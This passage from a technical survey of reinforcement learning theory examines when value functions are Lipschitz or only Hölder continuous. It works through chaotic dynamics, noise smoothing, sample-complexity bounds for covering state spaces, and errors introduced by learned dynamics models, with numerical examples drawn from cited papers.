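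λ is a long-run average that includes the policy's reactions, while the dynamics constant L_P describes the worst single step. The frictionless cart from the previous section has an L_P slightly above 1.01, but its λ is 0 when nobody pushes it, because the separation does not grow exponentially.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, compare this growth with the discounting. They assume that the reward is Lipschitz and that the gap never exceeds a fixed multiple of δ · e^(λt). The rewards of two copies then differ after t steps by at most a constant times δ · e^(λt), and discounting multiplies this bound by γ^t. If λ is below −log γ, these discounted bounds shrink geometrically and sum to a constant times δ, so V is Lipschitz at the starting state. For γ = 0.99, −log γ is 0.01005, or growth of about 1% per step. This is the condition γL_P < 1 with the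 average growth rate in place of the worst case.

If λ exceeds −log γ, the geometric sum no longer converges, but the state space is bounded and so are the differences in reward. The gap reaches its full size after about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on, the rewards may differ by as much as they ever can, but discounting has already multiplied them by

γ^T = δ^(−log γ / λ)

The differences before step T add up to an amount of the same order. The guarantee is therefore

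|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ C · δ^α, with α = −log γ / λ

This is Hölder continuity with an exponent α below 1. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 10% per step, α is about 0.105, and halving the width of the bound requires a known state about 700 times closer.

Wang and colleagues show with an example that no larger exponent is possible in general. The state is a number between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy multiplies it by θ, with clipping at the ends of the interval, and the penalty is the absolute value of the state. Let θ be 1.1 and γ be 0.99. A system that starts at 0 stays there and incurs no penalty. If it starts at one millionth instead, it reaches 1 after 145 steps and then incurs a penalty of 1 at every step. With discounting, those later penalties alone add up to 100 × 0.99^145, or about 23, and the largest possible total is 100. Moving the state by one millionth therefore changes the value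 by at least 23, an average slope of at least 23 million. Starting at one trillionth still gives a total penalty of more than 5.

This infinite constant comes from the policy, not the environment. With θ = 0.9, the same system converges to 0, and the total cost is about 9.2 times the distance from 0. The best policy goes to 0 at once, and its value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Even the bad policy's value function is locally Lipschitz everywhere except at 0, the unstable equilibrium.

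The theorem limits how rough V can be, but V can still be smooth when λ is above the threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a constant value function no matter how fast trajectories separate. They expect the exponent to be accurate when trajectories that have moved apart continue to have different costs, as they do with quadratic costs.

### A value function with no gradient anywhere

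Separation can also make V rough at every state. Let the state be a point on a circle of circumference 1, measured as a number s between 0 and 1, and let each step double it, dropping any whole part. So 0.3 goes to 0.6, and 0.6 goes to 0.2. The reward is cos(2πs), a single smooth wave around the circle. Actions have no effect. After t steps the state is 2^t · s, apart from whole turns that don't change the cosine, so the value function is

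V(s) = Σ γ^t · cos(2π · 2^t · s)

This is a Weierstrass function, a sum of waves with heights a^t and frequencies proportional to b^t. Weierstrass proved that some functions of this form are continuous but have no derivative anywhere, though his proof did not cover b = 2. Wang and colleagues cite Hardy's 1916 result that such a function is nowhere differentiable whenever a is below 1 and ab is at least 1. Here a is γ and b is 2, so V has no derivative at any state when γ is at least ½.

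The reward constant L_r is 2π and the dynamics constant L_P is 2. For γ below ½, the formula L_r / (1 − γL_P) gives a finite bound of 2π / (1 − 2γ), which is about 31 at γ = 0.4 and 314 at γ = 0.49. At γ = ½, the formula no longer gives a finite bound and the value function no longer has a derivative. The Lyapunov threshold is also γ = ½, where −log γ equals λ = log 2.

With γ = 0.9, V(0) is 10. Moving the state by 2^(−20), slightly less than a millionth of the circle, lowers V by about 0.49, which is a slope of more than 500,000. Unlike in the clipped example, restricting attention to a better part of the state space doesn't help. Lipschitz functions have derivatives almost everywhere, so V cannot be Lipschitz on any interval. Its exponent α is 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.0145 at γ = 0.99. A larger γ makes V rougher because it gives more weight to later rewards, which depend on finer details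 of the starting state.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested three standard control tasks: a single pendulum, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot and a one-legged hopping robot. They fixed the starting state and plotted the policy objective, which is the policy's return as a function of its parameters, rather than V against the state. Their theory gives the policy objective the same exponent α. Changing the parameters changes the actions, which change the next state, where V may be rough.

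Each experiment started with a random neural-network policy and moved its parameters in small steps along an estimated gradient. The pendulum's return followed almost a straight line. So did the hopper's at γ = 0.8, but it became uneven at 0.9 and looked completely irregular at 0.99. Acrobot's return also became rougher as γ increased. The theory predicts this pattern, since a larger γ lowers the threshold −log γ.

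When a policy has too many parameters to plot the return in every direction, Wang and colleagues use random samples. They draw parameters from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ around the current policy, compute the return of each draw, and measure the variance of the returns for several small values of σ. If the return is Lipschitz, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so the plot of log variance against log σ should have a slope of about 2 or more. If changes in the return scale as distance to the power α, the slope is 2α. At γ = 0.9 the slope was 1.98 for the pendulum and far below 2 for the hopper, and the estimate of α for Acrobot was 0.43.

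The test covers only the scales at which σ was sampled. The experiments also cut off each return after 1,000 steps, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth at a fine enough scale. The experiments therefore show that the return is very steep at the scales an optimiser uses, which is the practical problem, but they cannot show that the return has no derivative.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for changes in the state under trained policies. On seven simulated tasks, they started copies 0.0001 apart and followed them for 1,000 steps. Policies trained with Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and practises inside it, had average exponents from 0.0149 to 0.1688. Training used γ = 0.99, so all seven averages were above the threshold of 0.01005. For these averages, the theory guarantees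 exponents α from about 0.67 down to 0.06.

The exponent was 0 in every task when the controller did nothing, so the trained policies caused the separation. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced converging trajectories on the three simplest tasks and diverging ones on the walking and running tasks. In one test with SAC, tilting a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start made its trajectory diverge after about 50 steps and changed its total reward considerably.

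The exponent can be large even when differences in value are small. Dreamer V3 had its highest exponent on a task in which the robot only has to stand, where it earned an average of 973 out of a possible 1,000. Most starting states must therefore have had nearly the same return, even if the small differences between them were irregular. Young and Pugeault also trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on diverging predictions. The penalty lowered six of the seven exponents with little overall loss of reward, but only one fell below the threshold.

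### Do finite horizons and noise solve the problem?

Real episodes end, and Wang and colleagues agree that the policy objective is smooth if the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. But Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that the bound on the Lipschitz constant then grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the clipped example with growth of 10% per step, the value function for a 1,000-step episode has a slope of about 10³⁸ at 0. Ending the episode at that point makes the constant finite but hardly changes the values. Starting at one millionth instead of 0 adds about 26 to the total cost, and less than 0.01 of that comes from after step 1,000.

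Finite horizons don't remove the jumps that goal rewards cause either, and can make them larger. Suppose the swimmer has 20 steps left and there is no discounting. The swimmer can just reach the goal from position 0, but not from any point farther left. V drops from 1 to 0 immediately to the left of position 0, so the deadline replaces many small jumps with a single jump the size of the full reward.

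Adding noise to the dynamics is a better way to bound the slope. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 after each doubling in the circle example, later doublings amplify the noise along with the state, so after about nine steps the state is almost unrelated to where it started. Averaged over the noise, the cosine terms beyond that point almost cancel out, leaving only the first few. With γ = 0.99, the slope of V is then at most about 2,900, and V has derivatives of every order.

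The Lipschitz constant is still large for this function. Without the later waves, V stays between about −8.4 and 8.4. With a constant of 2,900, knowing V at one state narrows this range only for states within about 0.006 of it. Halving the noise roughly doubles the constant.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues make a stronger claim for noise, arguing that random transitions can make the Wasserstein constant of the dynamics much smaller than the rate at which individual trajectories separate. If γ times that constant is below 1, the distribution of returns changes smoothly with the state, and so does its mean, V. They acknowledge that this doesn't help in fully observed deterministic systems, where the constant and the rate are equal.

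However, their theorem assumes the smaller Wasserstein constant rather than deriving it from noise. Adding the same noise everywhere generally doesn't make the constant smaller. For example, two Gaussians on a line with equal variance and centres x apart are at Wasserstein distance x, the same distance as the two points without noise. In the circle example, the smoothing comes from the overlap between next-state distributions, which total variation measures.

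Noise in the policy can also smooth the objective. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) studies policies that add Gaussian noise to each action. The expected return of such a policy averages Q over nearby actions, which blurs fine irregularities the way heat diffusion blurs differences in temperature. The variance of the noise corresponds to diffusion time, so more noise means more blurring.

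In their experiments, a hopping robot learned to stand when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5. At 0.005 the objective remained too rough, and at 5 the noise smoothed away the solution. In another task, a drone with two propellers could balance only if both produced equal force. Training that started from the optimal policy lost it after one round of updates and never recovered. The drone's dynamics were not chaotic, but the good policies formed a spike so narrow that averaging removed it.

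The smoother function is the value of a noisy policy. If the engineer switches the noise off after training to deploy the robot, the relevant value function is the rough one again. Gradually reducing the noise during training also brings the roughness back.

### Smooth training losses can hide a rough value function

Training a value network reveals little about whether the value function it is learning has jumps or unbounded slopes. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) contrasts the rough policy objective with the loss used to train the value network, which is the squared difference between its predictions and their targets. For a fixed set of targets, this loss changes smoothly with the network's weights, even if the value function that the targets estimate has an infinite Lipschitz constant, because standard networks respond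 to a small change in their weights with a proportionally small change in output.

The contrast matters because the two parts of the algorithm learn together. Policy gradient methods change the policy in the direction that seems to increase the return, and they use the value network to judge whether an action did better than expected. If the policy's parameters move by β₁, the true values can change by an amount proportional to β₁^α, which is much larger than β₁ when both β₁ and α are small. One update of size β₂ changes the network's predictions only in proportion to β₂. To keep up, the network needs at least

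K₁ β₁^α / (K₂ β₂)

updates for each policy update, where K₁ and K₂ are constants that do not depend on the step sizes. With both step sizes at 0.0007, the setting for most of the paper's tasks, this is K₁/K₂ when α is 1 and 38 times as much when α is ½. Nobody knows K₁ and K₂, so the formula cannot tell an engineer how many updates to use. It also treats the largest change that the Hölder bound allows as if it were the typical change.

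Wang and colleagues tested the practical advice on five simulated robots. Their baseline was the basic policy gradient method, which updates the value network once per round. They compared it with PPO, a popular method that limits how much each update can change the policy. With 50 or more value-network updates per round, the basic method matched PPO on three robots and outperformed it on the two most complex ones. The errors in the value estimates also fell as the number of updates increased. But more updates would help an undertrained network even if the true value function were perfectly smooth, so the experiments do not show whether a lack of smoothness explains the improvement.

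## Bounding the error at states outside the data

If V has a finite Lipschitz constant, its value at one state limits how wrong a trained network can be at nearby states. The limit loosens in proportion to distance. A guarantee for the whole state space therefore requires data throughout it, and the amount needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

### Why the bound needs two constants

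Let V̂ be the trained network, L_net its Lipschitz constant and sᵢ a state in the data. The error at a new state s is the sum of three differences:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [V̂(s) − V̂(sᵢ)] + [V̂(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ)] + [V(sᵢ) − V(s)]

The first difference is at most L_net · d(s, sᵢ) in size, and the last is at most L* · d(s, sᵢ). The middle one is the error at the data point. Therefore

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ |V̂(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ)| + (L_net + L*) · d(s, sᵢ)

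This holds for every data point, so the best bound comes from whichever point makes the right-hand side smallest, usually the nearest.

The bound needs both constants because either function can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a network predicts −4.52 everywhere in the round room. Its constant is 0, and its prediction is exactly right two metres from the charger. A bound that used only the network's constant would put the error at zero everywhere, but the error is 9.85 at the wall, two metres farther out. Adding L* gives a bound of 5.70 × 2, or 11.4, which is above the actual error. If instead V is flat and the network has a spike between two data points, all of the error comes from the network's variation, which L_net bounds.

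Of the two constants, only L_net describes a function that an engineer can inspect. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) draw the same distinction in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*. Verification tools compute how much a trained network's output can change when its input changes. Ataei and colleagues instead bound the difference between a network and an unknown function, which requires an assumption about that function, in their case that its Lipschitz constant is known.

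A bound based on the sum L_net + L* can be much larger than the actual error, because it allows for the network rising where V falls. For the first section's network, which continues in a straight line beyond two metres, the bound at the wall is 2 × (3.44 + 5.70), or 18.3. The actual error is 3.0, because both functions slope downwards. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, instead uses the Lipschitz constant of the error V̂ − V. Beyond two metres that constant is 2.26, which gives a bound of 4.5. But computing it requires knowing V, so it is no easier to obtain than L*.

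In reinforcement learning, the error at the data point is also hard to observe. The targets are bootstrapped, so a training loss of zero means only that the predictions are consistent with one another at the data points, and they can still all be wrong.

### The upper and lower envelopes

Suppose we know V exactly at some states, and we also know a number L that is at least L*. Then V lies between two envelopes formed by the cones from the first section. The upper envelope is the lowest of the ceilings at each state, and the lower envelope is the highest of the floors.

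*Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) proves that the lower envelope never exceeds V, equals V at every data point, is Lipschitz with constant L, and falls short of V by at most 2L times the distance to the nearest data point. The factor 2 arises because, away from a data point, V may rise at rate L while the envelope falls at rate L. The upper envelope also equals V at every data point and is Lipschitz with constant L, but it never falls below V and exceeds V by at most the same bound.

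The midpoint between the envelopes is a better prediction. At distance x from the nearest data point, the envelopes are at most 2Lx apart, so the midpoint is wrong by at most Lx. No other prediction has a smaller worst-case error, because both envelopes fit the data and satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so either could be the true V. In the first section's example, where V at 1.5 metres had to lie between −4.30 and −1.68, the midpoint is −2.99. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 1.31 and is actually 0.18.

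If each observed value may have a measurement error of up to e, the upper envelope has to move up by e and the lower one down by e, which adds e to the midpoint's error bound.

### Counting the points

How many data points does it take to guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere? Take the unit cube in d dimensions with the maximum metric, in which the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. The midpoint prediction meets the target if every state lies within ε/L of a data point. In this metric, the states within ε/L of a point form a cube with sides of 2ε/L. It takes L/2ε such cubes to span one edge, so the total is

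(L / 2ε)^d

rounding L/2ε up if it is not a whole number. With L = 100 and ε = 1, that is 50 points along each edge. The last column of the table gives the count for a network that fits every data point exactly and also has a constant of 100. Its error can grow at a rate of 200, so it needs points twice as close together.

| Dimensions | Midpoint of the envelopes | Network with constant 100 |
|---|---|---|
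| 2 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 17 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁴ |

A simulator that produces a million values per second would take about four hours to fill the six-dimensional grid and more than two quadrillion years to fill the 17-dimensional one. Walker2d, a standard simulated walking robot, has 17 state coordinates.

Rearranging the points would not help. The states within ε/L of a point fill a volume of at most (2ε/L)^d, so fewer than (L/2ε)^d points leave some state farther than ε/L from all of them. If every observed value is 0, the upper envelope at that state is above ε and the lower one is below −ε, so no single prediction is within ε of both. Choosing each point based on earlier results doesn't help either, because observing only zeros gives no information about where to sample next.

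A set's covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover it, and here it equals the grid count. The covering number depends on the set of states that matter, which may be much smaller than the cube. If a robot's joints and balance confine it to something like a two-dimensional surface within the 17 dimensions, the covering number grows like the square of L/ε rather than its 17th power. The count also uses the steepest slope everywhere, so bounds based on average smoothness can be lower.

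Random data are less efficient than a grid. In one dimension, *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) notes that m evenly spaced values of an L-Lipschitz function permit a worst-case error proportional to L/m, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Placing the points randomly increases the error by a factor of about log m, because the largest gap between neighbours grows by that factor. In two dimensions, putting at least one point in each of the 2,500 cells takes about 21,000 uniform draws on average.

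Noise further increases the number of samples needed. Averaging k noisy values reduces the typical error in proportion to 1/√k, so each cell needs on the order of 1/ε² values to reach an accuracy of ε. Multiplying by the number of cells gives a total proportional to ε^−(d+2), which is the best possible rate for Lipschitz value functions.

### Small on average, large somewhere

Most statistical learning bounds concern the average error over the distribution that produced the data. They also use covering numbers, but of a set of functions. This covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the set to lie within ε of one of them, and it is very large for Lipschitz functions. A function can have a bump of height ε or −ε in each of the N = (L/2ε)^d grid cells, with each bump falling at slope L to zero at the cell's edge. All 2^N such functions are L-Lipschitz,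 and any two differ by 2ε somewhere. The sample sizes in standard bounds are proportional to the logarithm of the covering number, and for Lipschitz functions this logarithm grows like N.

If error is averaged over states, changing a function in one small region hardly matters, so far fewer functions are needed to approximate the whole class. Bizeul and Klartag, in *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, study functions with Lipschitz constant 1 whose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. They achieve a mean squared error of ε with about d^(c/ε) noisy samples, where c is a constant. For a fixed ε, this number is a power of d, whereas nearest-neighbour methods need a number exponential in d. The advantage applies when the dimension is high and the required accuracy is modest. If the dimension is fixed and ε shrinks towards zero, the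 number of samples needed for average accuracy also becomes exponential in d.

A function with Lipschitz constant 1 is almost constant on average over high-dimensional Gaussian inputs. In 100 dimensions, two standard Gaussian inputs are typically about 14 apart, so the Lipschitz condition allows the function's values at them to differ by about 14. But the function's variance is at most 1, so predicting its mean everywhere gives a mean squared error of at most 1. The large differences that the condition permits occur at inputs that the data almost never contain.

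A small average error also does not bound the learned function's slopes. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, point out that even when the target is Lipschitz, a learned function that is nearly right almost everywhere may be as steep as one likes in the few places that remain. For Gaussian inputs, their algorithm avoids this by returning a function that satisfies the target's Lipschitz bound λ everywhere. It uses (d + 1)^poly(λ/ε) samples, where "poly" is some polynomial, so for fixed λ and ε the number of samples again grows as a power of the dimension.

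Even then, the error at a single state can be large. Suppose V and the network both have constant 100 on the unit cube and differ by 10 at one state. Their difference can shrink at a rate of up to 200, so it can vanish within a distance of 0.05. The average error from this one peak is

(10/100)^d · 10 / (d + 1)

which is 0.033 in two dimensions, about 1.4 millionths in six and 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ in 17. In six dimensions, an average error of two millionths is therefore compatible with an error of 10 at some state.

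In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function with a single input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as much. They also prove that when the target is itself a rectified-linear network with bounded weights, the number of samples needed for average accuracy grows polynomially with the input dimension, while the number needed for accuracy at every input grows exponentially. This holds even if the learner chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights bounded by 2, an accuracy of 1/1024 at every input takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

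### Maximising over actions seeks out errors

Reinforcement learning needs something closer to an error bound at every point because it uses predictions to choose actions. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0 and the predictions have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction has an expected value of 0, but the highest of them has an expected value of about 2.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction therefore tends to pick one whose value the network has overestimated. With continuous actions, an optimiser can climb a spike in the predicted values that is so narrow it hardly affects the average error.

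In Q-learning, the overestimate also enters the next training target. If each maximum adds 0.1 to the bias and γ is 0.99, the bias b in the Q-values satisfies b = 0.99 × (b + 0.1), so b is 9.9.

A bound that holds everywhere prevents this. Suppose Q̂ is within ε of the optimal Q* at every state and action. If the agent prefers action a to the best action, then Q̂ ranks a at least as high, so the true value of a is at most 2ε lower. The agent loses at most 2ε in this way at each step, and the discounted losses add up to at most

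2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 200ε. Keeping this bound to 1 requires ε = 0.005, and with L = 100 the grid then has 10,000 points along each edge. That makes 10⁸ points in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in six, even if the values at the grid points are exact.

The guarantee need not cover errors at states the agent will never reach, or underestimates of bad actions, because these are harmless. But which states the agent reaches depends on the policy it learns, so the distribution of the existing data does not show which errors can be ignored.

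### Learning Q from one long run

In *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, Shah and Xie (2018) prove a guarantee of this kind for learning from a single uninterrupted run. They assume a bounded state space in d dimensions, a finite set of actions, and rewards between 0 and R_max. The reward has Lipschitz constant M_r, and a constant M_p bounds how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state.

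The algorithm covers the state space with balls of radius h and stores one value for each ball and action. When the agent takes an action inside a ball, the algorithm computes a bootstrapped target and averages it with the others for that ball and action. The predictions in each target are weighted averages of the stored values at nearby ball centres. Once the agent has tried every action in every ball, the algorithm updates all the stored values at once, discards the averaged targets and starts again.

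Shah and Xie obtain the Lipschitz constant of Q* from the environment, by the total variation argument of the second section:

C = M_r + γ M_p R_max / (1 − γ)

For an error of at most ε, they set the radius to

h = ε (1 − γ) / (4C)

The constant C thus determines how the algorithm runs, as L does in exploration algorithms that take it as an input. Pooling the data in a ball of radius h adds an error proportional to C · h to the estimate of Q*. Bootstrapping can multiply this error by 1/(1 − γ), so h has to be smaller to compensate. If the engineer underestimates C, the balls are too large and the guarantee no longer holds.

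Bootstrapping requires a much finer cover. With M_r = M_p = R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 100. For ε = 1 the radius is 0.000025, so covering a unit square in the maximum metric takes 400 million balls, compared with 2,500 when V is known at the grid points.

The number of steps is proportional to the covering time, the expected number of steps until the agent has tried every action in every ball. In some environments it grows exponentially with the number of balls. Shah and Xie give the example of a corridor in which every step sends the agent back to the start with probability ½. They rule out such cases by assuming that, after some fixed number of steps, the agent has some minimum chance of being in any region, whatever its policy. Random exploration then gives an error of at most ε at every state and action, with high probability, after a number of steps that grows as ε^−(d+3), up to logarithmic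 factors.

They also prove that, in general, any algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^−(d+2) steps. In six dimensions, halving the error takes about 512 times as many steps with their method and at least 256 times as many with any method. Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, give offline and online methods that both match this bound by reusing old data. The offline method keeps every sample, and the online method drops only the earliest ones, whose targets contain the worst predictions.

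Zhao and Lai also treat unbounded state spaces. No finite run can cover such a space well enough to guarantee accuracy at every state, so they bound the average error over the states the agent visits in the long run. The rate stays the same, but the guarantee is weaker because a bound on the average error does not limit how much an agent loses by choosing the actions with the highest predicted values.

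### Planning for the worst environment

In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues start from a fixed set of recorded transitions and look for the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return. The worst case ranges over every deterministic environment that matches the recordings and whose reward and dynamics have Lipschitz constants no larger than L_r and L_P. The paper assumes both bounds are known in advance.

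Finding the exact worst case is a hard non-convex problem, so they compute a lower bound by joining recorded transitions into a broken trajectory. Suppose a recording ends at one state and the next recording starts a little way off. The real system would continue from the first state, and its remaining return can differ from the return at the second by at most the distance between them times the Lipschitz constant for the remaining steps. Over H steps, the guaranteed return is

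Σ [ r_t − L_(H−t) · gap_t ], with L_N = L_r (1 + L_P + … + L_P^(N−1))

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and gap_t is the length of the jump before recording t. If the recordings happen to form a complete trajectory from the starting state, every gap is zero and the bound equals the true return. With L_r = L_P = 1 and a gap of 0.1 before every step, the penalties add up to 5.5 over 10 steps and 505 over 100. If L_P is 1.1, the total over 100 steps is about 150,000.

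Finding the broken trajectory with the highest guaranteed return is a shortest-path problem, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of recordings. The guaranteed return falls short of the true return by at most a constant times the largest distance from any state to the nearest recording of each action. If this shortfall is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best returns, the algorithm finds an optimal sequence of actions.

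Fonteneau and colleagues tested the method on a robot that has to get past a puddle with highly negative rewards. They compared it with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly trains a function approximator, here a set of decision trees, on bootstrapped targets. When the data covered the whole area, both methods led the robot around the puddle. They then deleted the recordings with highly negative rewards. Fitted Q iteration estimated the missing values from the surrounding data and led the robot through the puddle, while the cautious method still led it around.

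The cautious method avoided the puddle because crossing the hole in the data would have required long jumps, each with a large penalty. It would also have avoided the hole if the rewards there had been excellent. The guaranteed return was "rather conservative" even with the full data, so in this experiment it was more useful for ranking plans than for predicting their returns.

### Bounds on the return of an untested policy

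A hospital may want to use records of past treatment to estimate how a new treatment policy would perform before trying it. In *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020) compute upper and lower bounds on a new policy's return using data from other policies. They assume deterministic rewards and transitions and a Q-function with Lipschitz constant at most η.

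The data contain rewards and next states but not Q-values, so there are no known values at which to place the cones. Tang and colleagues instead start with an upper limit on Q at each recorded state-action pair that is certain to be high enough, and build the upper envelope from these limits. They then apply the Bellman equation at each recorded pair, adding the observed reward to γ times the envelope's average value at the next state under the new policy. This gives tighter upper limits that are still valid, and they repeat the process with these new limits. A parallel calculation raises the lower limits. The bounds tighten with every round and remain valid throughout, so the user can stop at any time.

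The final width follows from a short calculation. Let W be the largest gap between the two envelopes anywhere, and let ρ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. At a recorded pair, both limits contain the same reward, so they differ by at most γW. Moving up to ρ away adds at most 2ηρ. Hence W ≤ γW + 2ηρ, and

W ≤ 2ηρ / (1 − γ)

The covering radius shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) with n recordings in d dimensions, so halving the width takes about 2^d times as much data.

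Tang and colleagues choose η with the formula L_r / (1 − γL_P), which they prove for the optimal policy and for policies that take the same action everywhere. They estimate L_r and L_P by the largest slopes in the recorded rewards and next states. Such estimates tend to be too low, so the algorithm checks whether the upper limit falls below the lower limit at any recorded pair. If it does, no function with constant η can satisfy the Bellman equation at all the recorded pairs, and the algorithm increases η by 10% and starts again.

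In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the first η usually passed. But passing shows only that some function with constant η fits the data, and the true Q-function may have a larger constant. They acknowledge that data alone generally cannot identify the true constant.

They knew the true constant only in an artificial environment, where they had designed the Q-function and the constant was 2. For a pendulum with γ = 0.95 they used η = 10. For a simulator of HIV treatment, which has six state variables and four actions, they used η = 40 and lowered γ to 0.75 to obtain "a reasonable Lipschitz constant". With γ = 0.75 the formula allows L_P to be as large as 1.33, compared with 1.01 at γ = 0.99. The lower γ also changes the return being estimated, because rewards ten steps ahead then count for less than 6% of their full amount. In all three environments the intervals narrowed with more recordings,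 but they are certain to contain the true return only if η is large enough.

### More derivatives, fewer samples

The rate ε^−(d+2) is the best possible if the Lipschitz condition is the only assumption. Smoother value functions permit a better one. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, assume ν continuous derivatives, with the last of them Lipschitz, so ν = 0 is the ordinary Lipschitz case. More precisely, they require each Bellman update to turn a function of this kind into another one, without increasing its derivatives by more than a fixed factor plus a constant. The number of samples then grows as

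ε^(−2 − d/(ν+1))

where d counts the dimensions of states and actions together. This time the algorithm may query a simulator at any state and action.

The exponent follows from how well simple functions fit smooth ones. In a cell of width h, a constant fits a Lipschitz function with an error proportional to h. A straight line fits a function with a Lipschitz first derivative with an error proportional to h², and a polynomial of degree ν fits a function with a Lipschitz νth derivative with an error proportional to h^(ν+1). An error of ε therefore allows cells about ε^(1/(ν+1)) wide. Covering d dimensions takes about ε^(−d/(ν+1)) such cells, and noise multiplies the number of samples by the usual factor of 1/ε². The table shows how many times more samples it takes to halve the error.

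| ν | 6 dimensions | 17 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 524,288 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,448 |
| 2 | 16 | 203 |
| 5 | 8 | 29 |

Maran and colleagues approximate Q with sums of sine and cosine waves over the whole space instead of separate cells. Ordinary regression on these waves can fail because the part of Q they cannot represent may distort the fit, by an amount that grows with the number of waves. When d is above 2ν + 2, adding waves need not reduce this distortion. The algorithm avoids the problem by randomly shifting each query. The answers then average to a smoothed version of Q that the waves can represent exactly, and the smoothing changes Q by no more than the permitted error.

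No algorithm can have a better exponent, because this many samples are needed even for a one-step decision problem, finding the maximum of a smooth function from noisy values. But the formula omits a factor that is exponential in both the dimension d and the number of steps H. Maran and colleagues prove that every algorithm for Lipschitz decision processes needs at least C^(dH) · ε^(−d−2) samples in the worst case, for some C above 1, so this factor is also unavoidable.

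Extra derivatives are also a demanding assumption for optimal value functions. The maximum of two smooth functions usually has a kink where they cross, so maximizing over actions can make the value function non-differentiable even when the reward and dynamics are smooth. Random transitions can average the kink away, but deterministic ones generally preserve it. In the round room, V has a kink every half metre, which limits it to ν = 0.

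The algorithm also requires the value of ν. If the engineer assumes too few derivatives, the guarantee still holds but the algorithm needs more samples than necessary, whereas assuming too many makes it use too few waves and the guarantee fails. If the true ν is 0 and the engineer assumes 1, the error is on the order of √ε instead of ε. A target error of 0.01 may then give an actual error of 0.1, which more samples at the same number of waves would not reduce.

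## Errors from learned dynamics and untried actions

Some agents learn a model of the environment that predicts the distribution of next states for any state and action. They can then practise inside the model, which is usually cheaper and safer than practising on a real robot. But the values they compute this way can differ from the real ones when the model is wrong. If the value function is Lipschitz, a small error in the predicted next state causes only a limited error in value.

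### From model error to value error

Fix a policy. Let V be its value function in the real environment and V_M its value function in the model. Suppose that the model's rewards are correct and that, for every state and action, its next-state distribution is within Wasserstein distance Δ of the real one. The immediate rewards cancel, so V and V_M differ at a state by γ times the difference in expected next value. For each action, that difference has two parts:

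E[V] − E_M[V_M] = (E[V] − E_M[V]) + E_M[V − V_M]

where E averages over the real next states and E_M over the model's. The first part compares the same function under two distributions at most Δ apart, so it is at most L_V · Δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. The second part is at most D, the largest difference between V and V_M anywhere. Hence D ≤ γ(L_V Δ + D), and

D ≤ γ L_V Δ / (1 − γ)

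If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100. With Δ = 0.001, or one millimetre if distances are in metres, the bound is 9.9 for L_V = 100 and 990 for L_V = 10,000. The second bound is almost ten times the whole range of values, so it is uninformative. The formula for L_V in terms of rewards and dynamics gives exactly these two constants when L_r = 1 and L_P is 1 or 1.01, respectively.

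A version of an example by Asadi and colleagues shows that an error of 9.9 can actually occur. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and the real state never changes. The model wrongly adds 0.001 to the state at each step. Starting from 0, the real rewards are all 0, while the model's rewards are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on, with a discounted sum of 9.9.

When V jumps, a tiny model error can cause a large value error. In the river from the third section, a swimmer at position 0.90 reaches the goal in exactly two steps. If the model underestimates each step by one millionth, it predicts that the swimmer falls just short and needs a third step, so the predicted value is 0.81 instead of 0.9. This error occurs only between 0.90 and 0.900002, with similar narrow intervals at the other jumps. A better model makes the intervals narrower but leaves the error of 0.09 unchanged.

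Decomposing the difference the other way gives the same bound with the Lipschitz constant of V_M in place of L_V. This is an advantage because an engineer can inspect the model, whereas the bounds in the previous section need the true constant.

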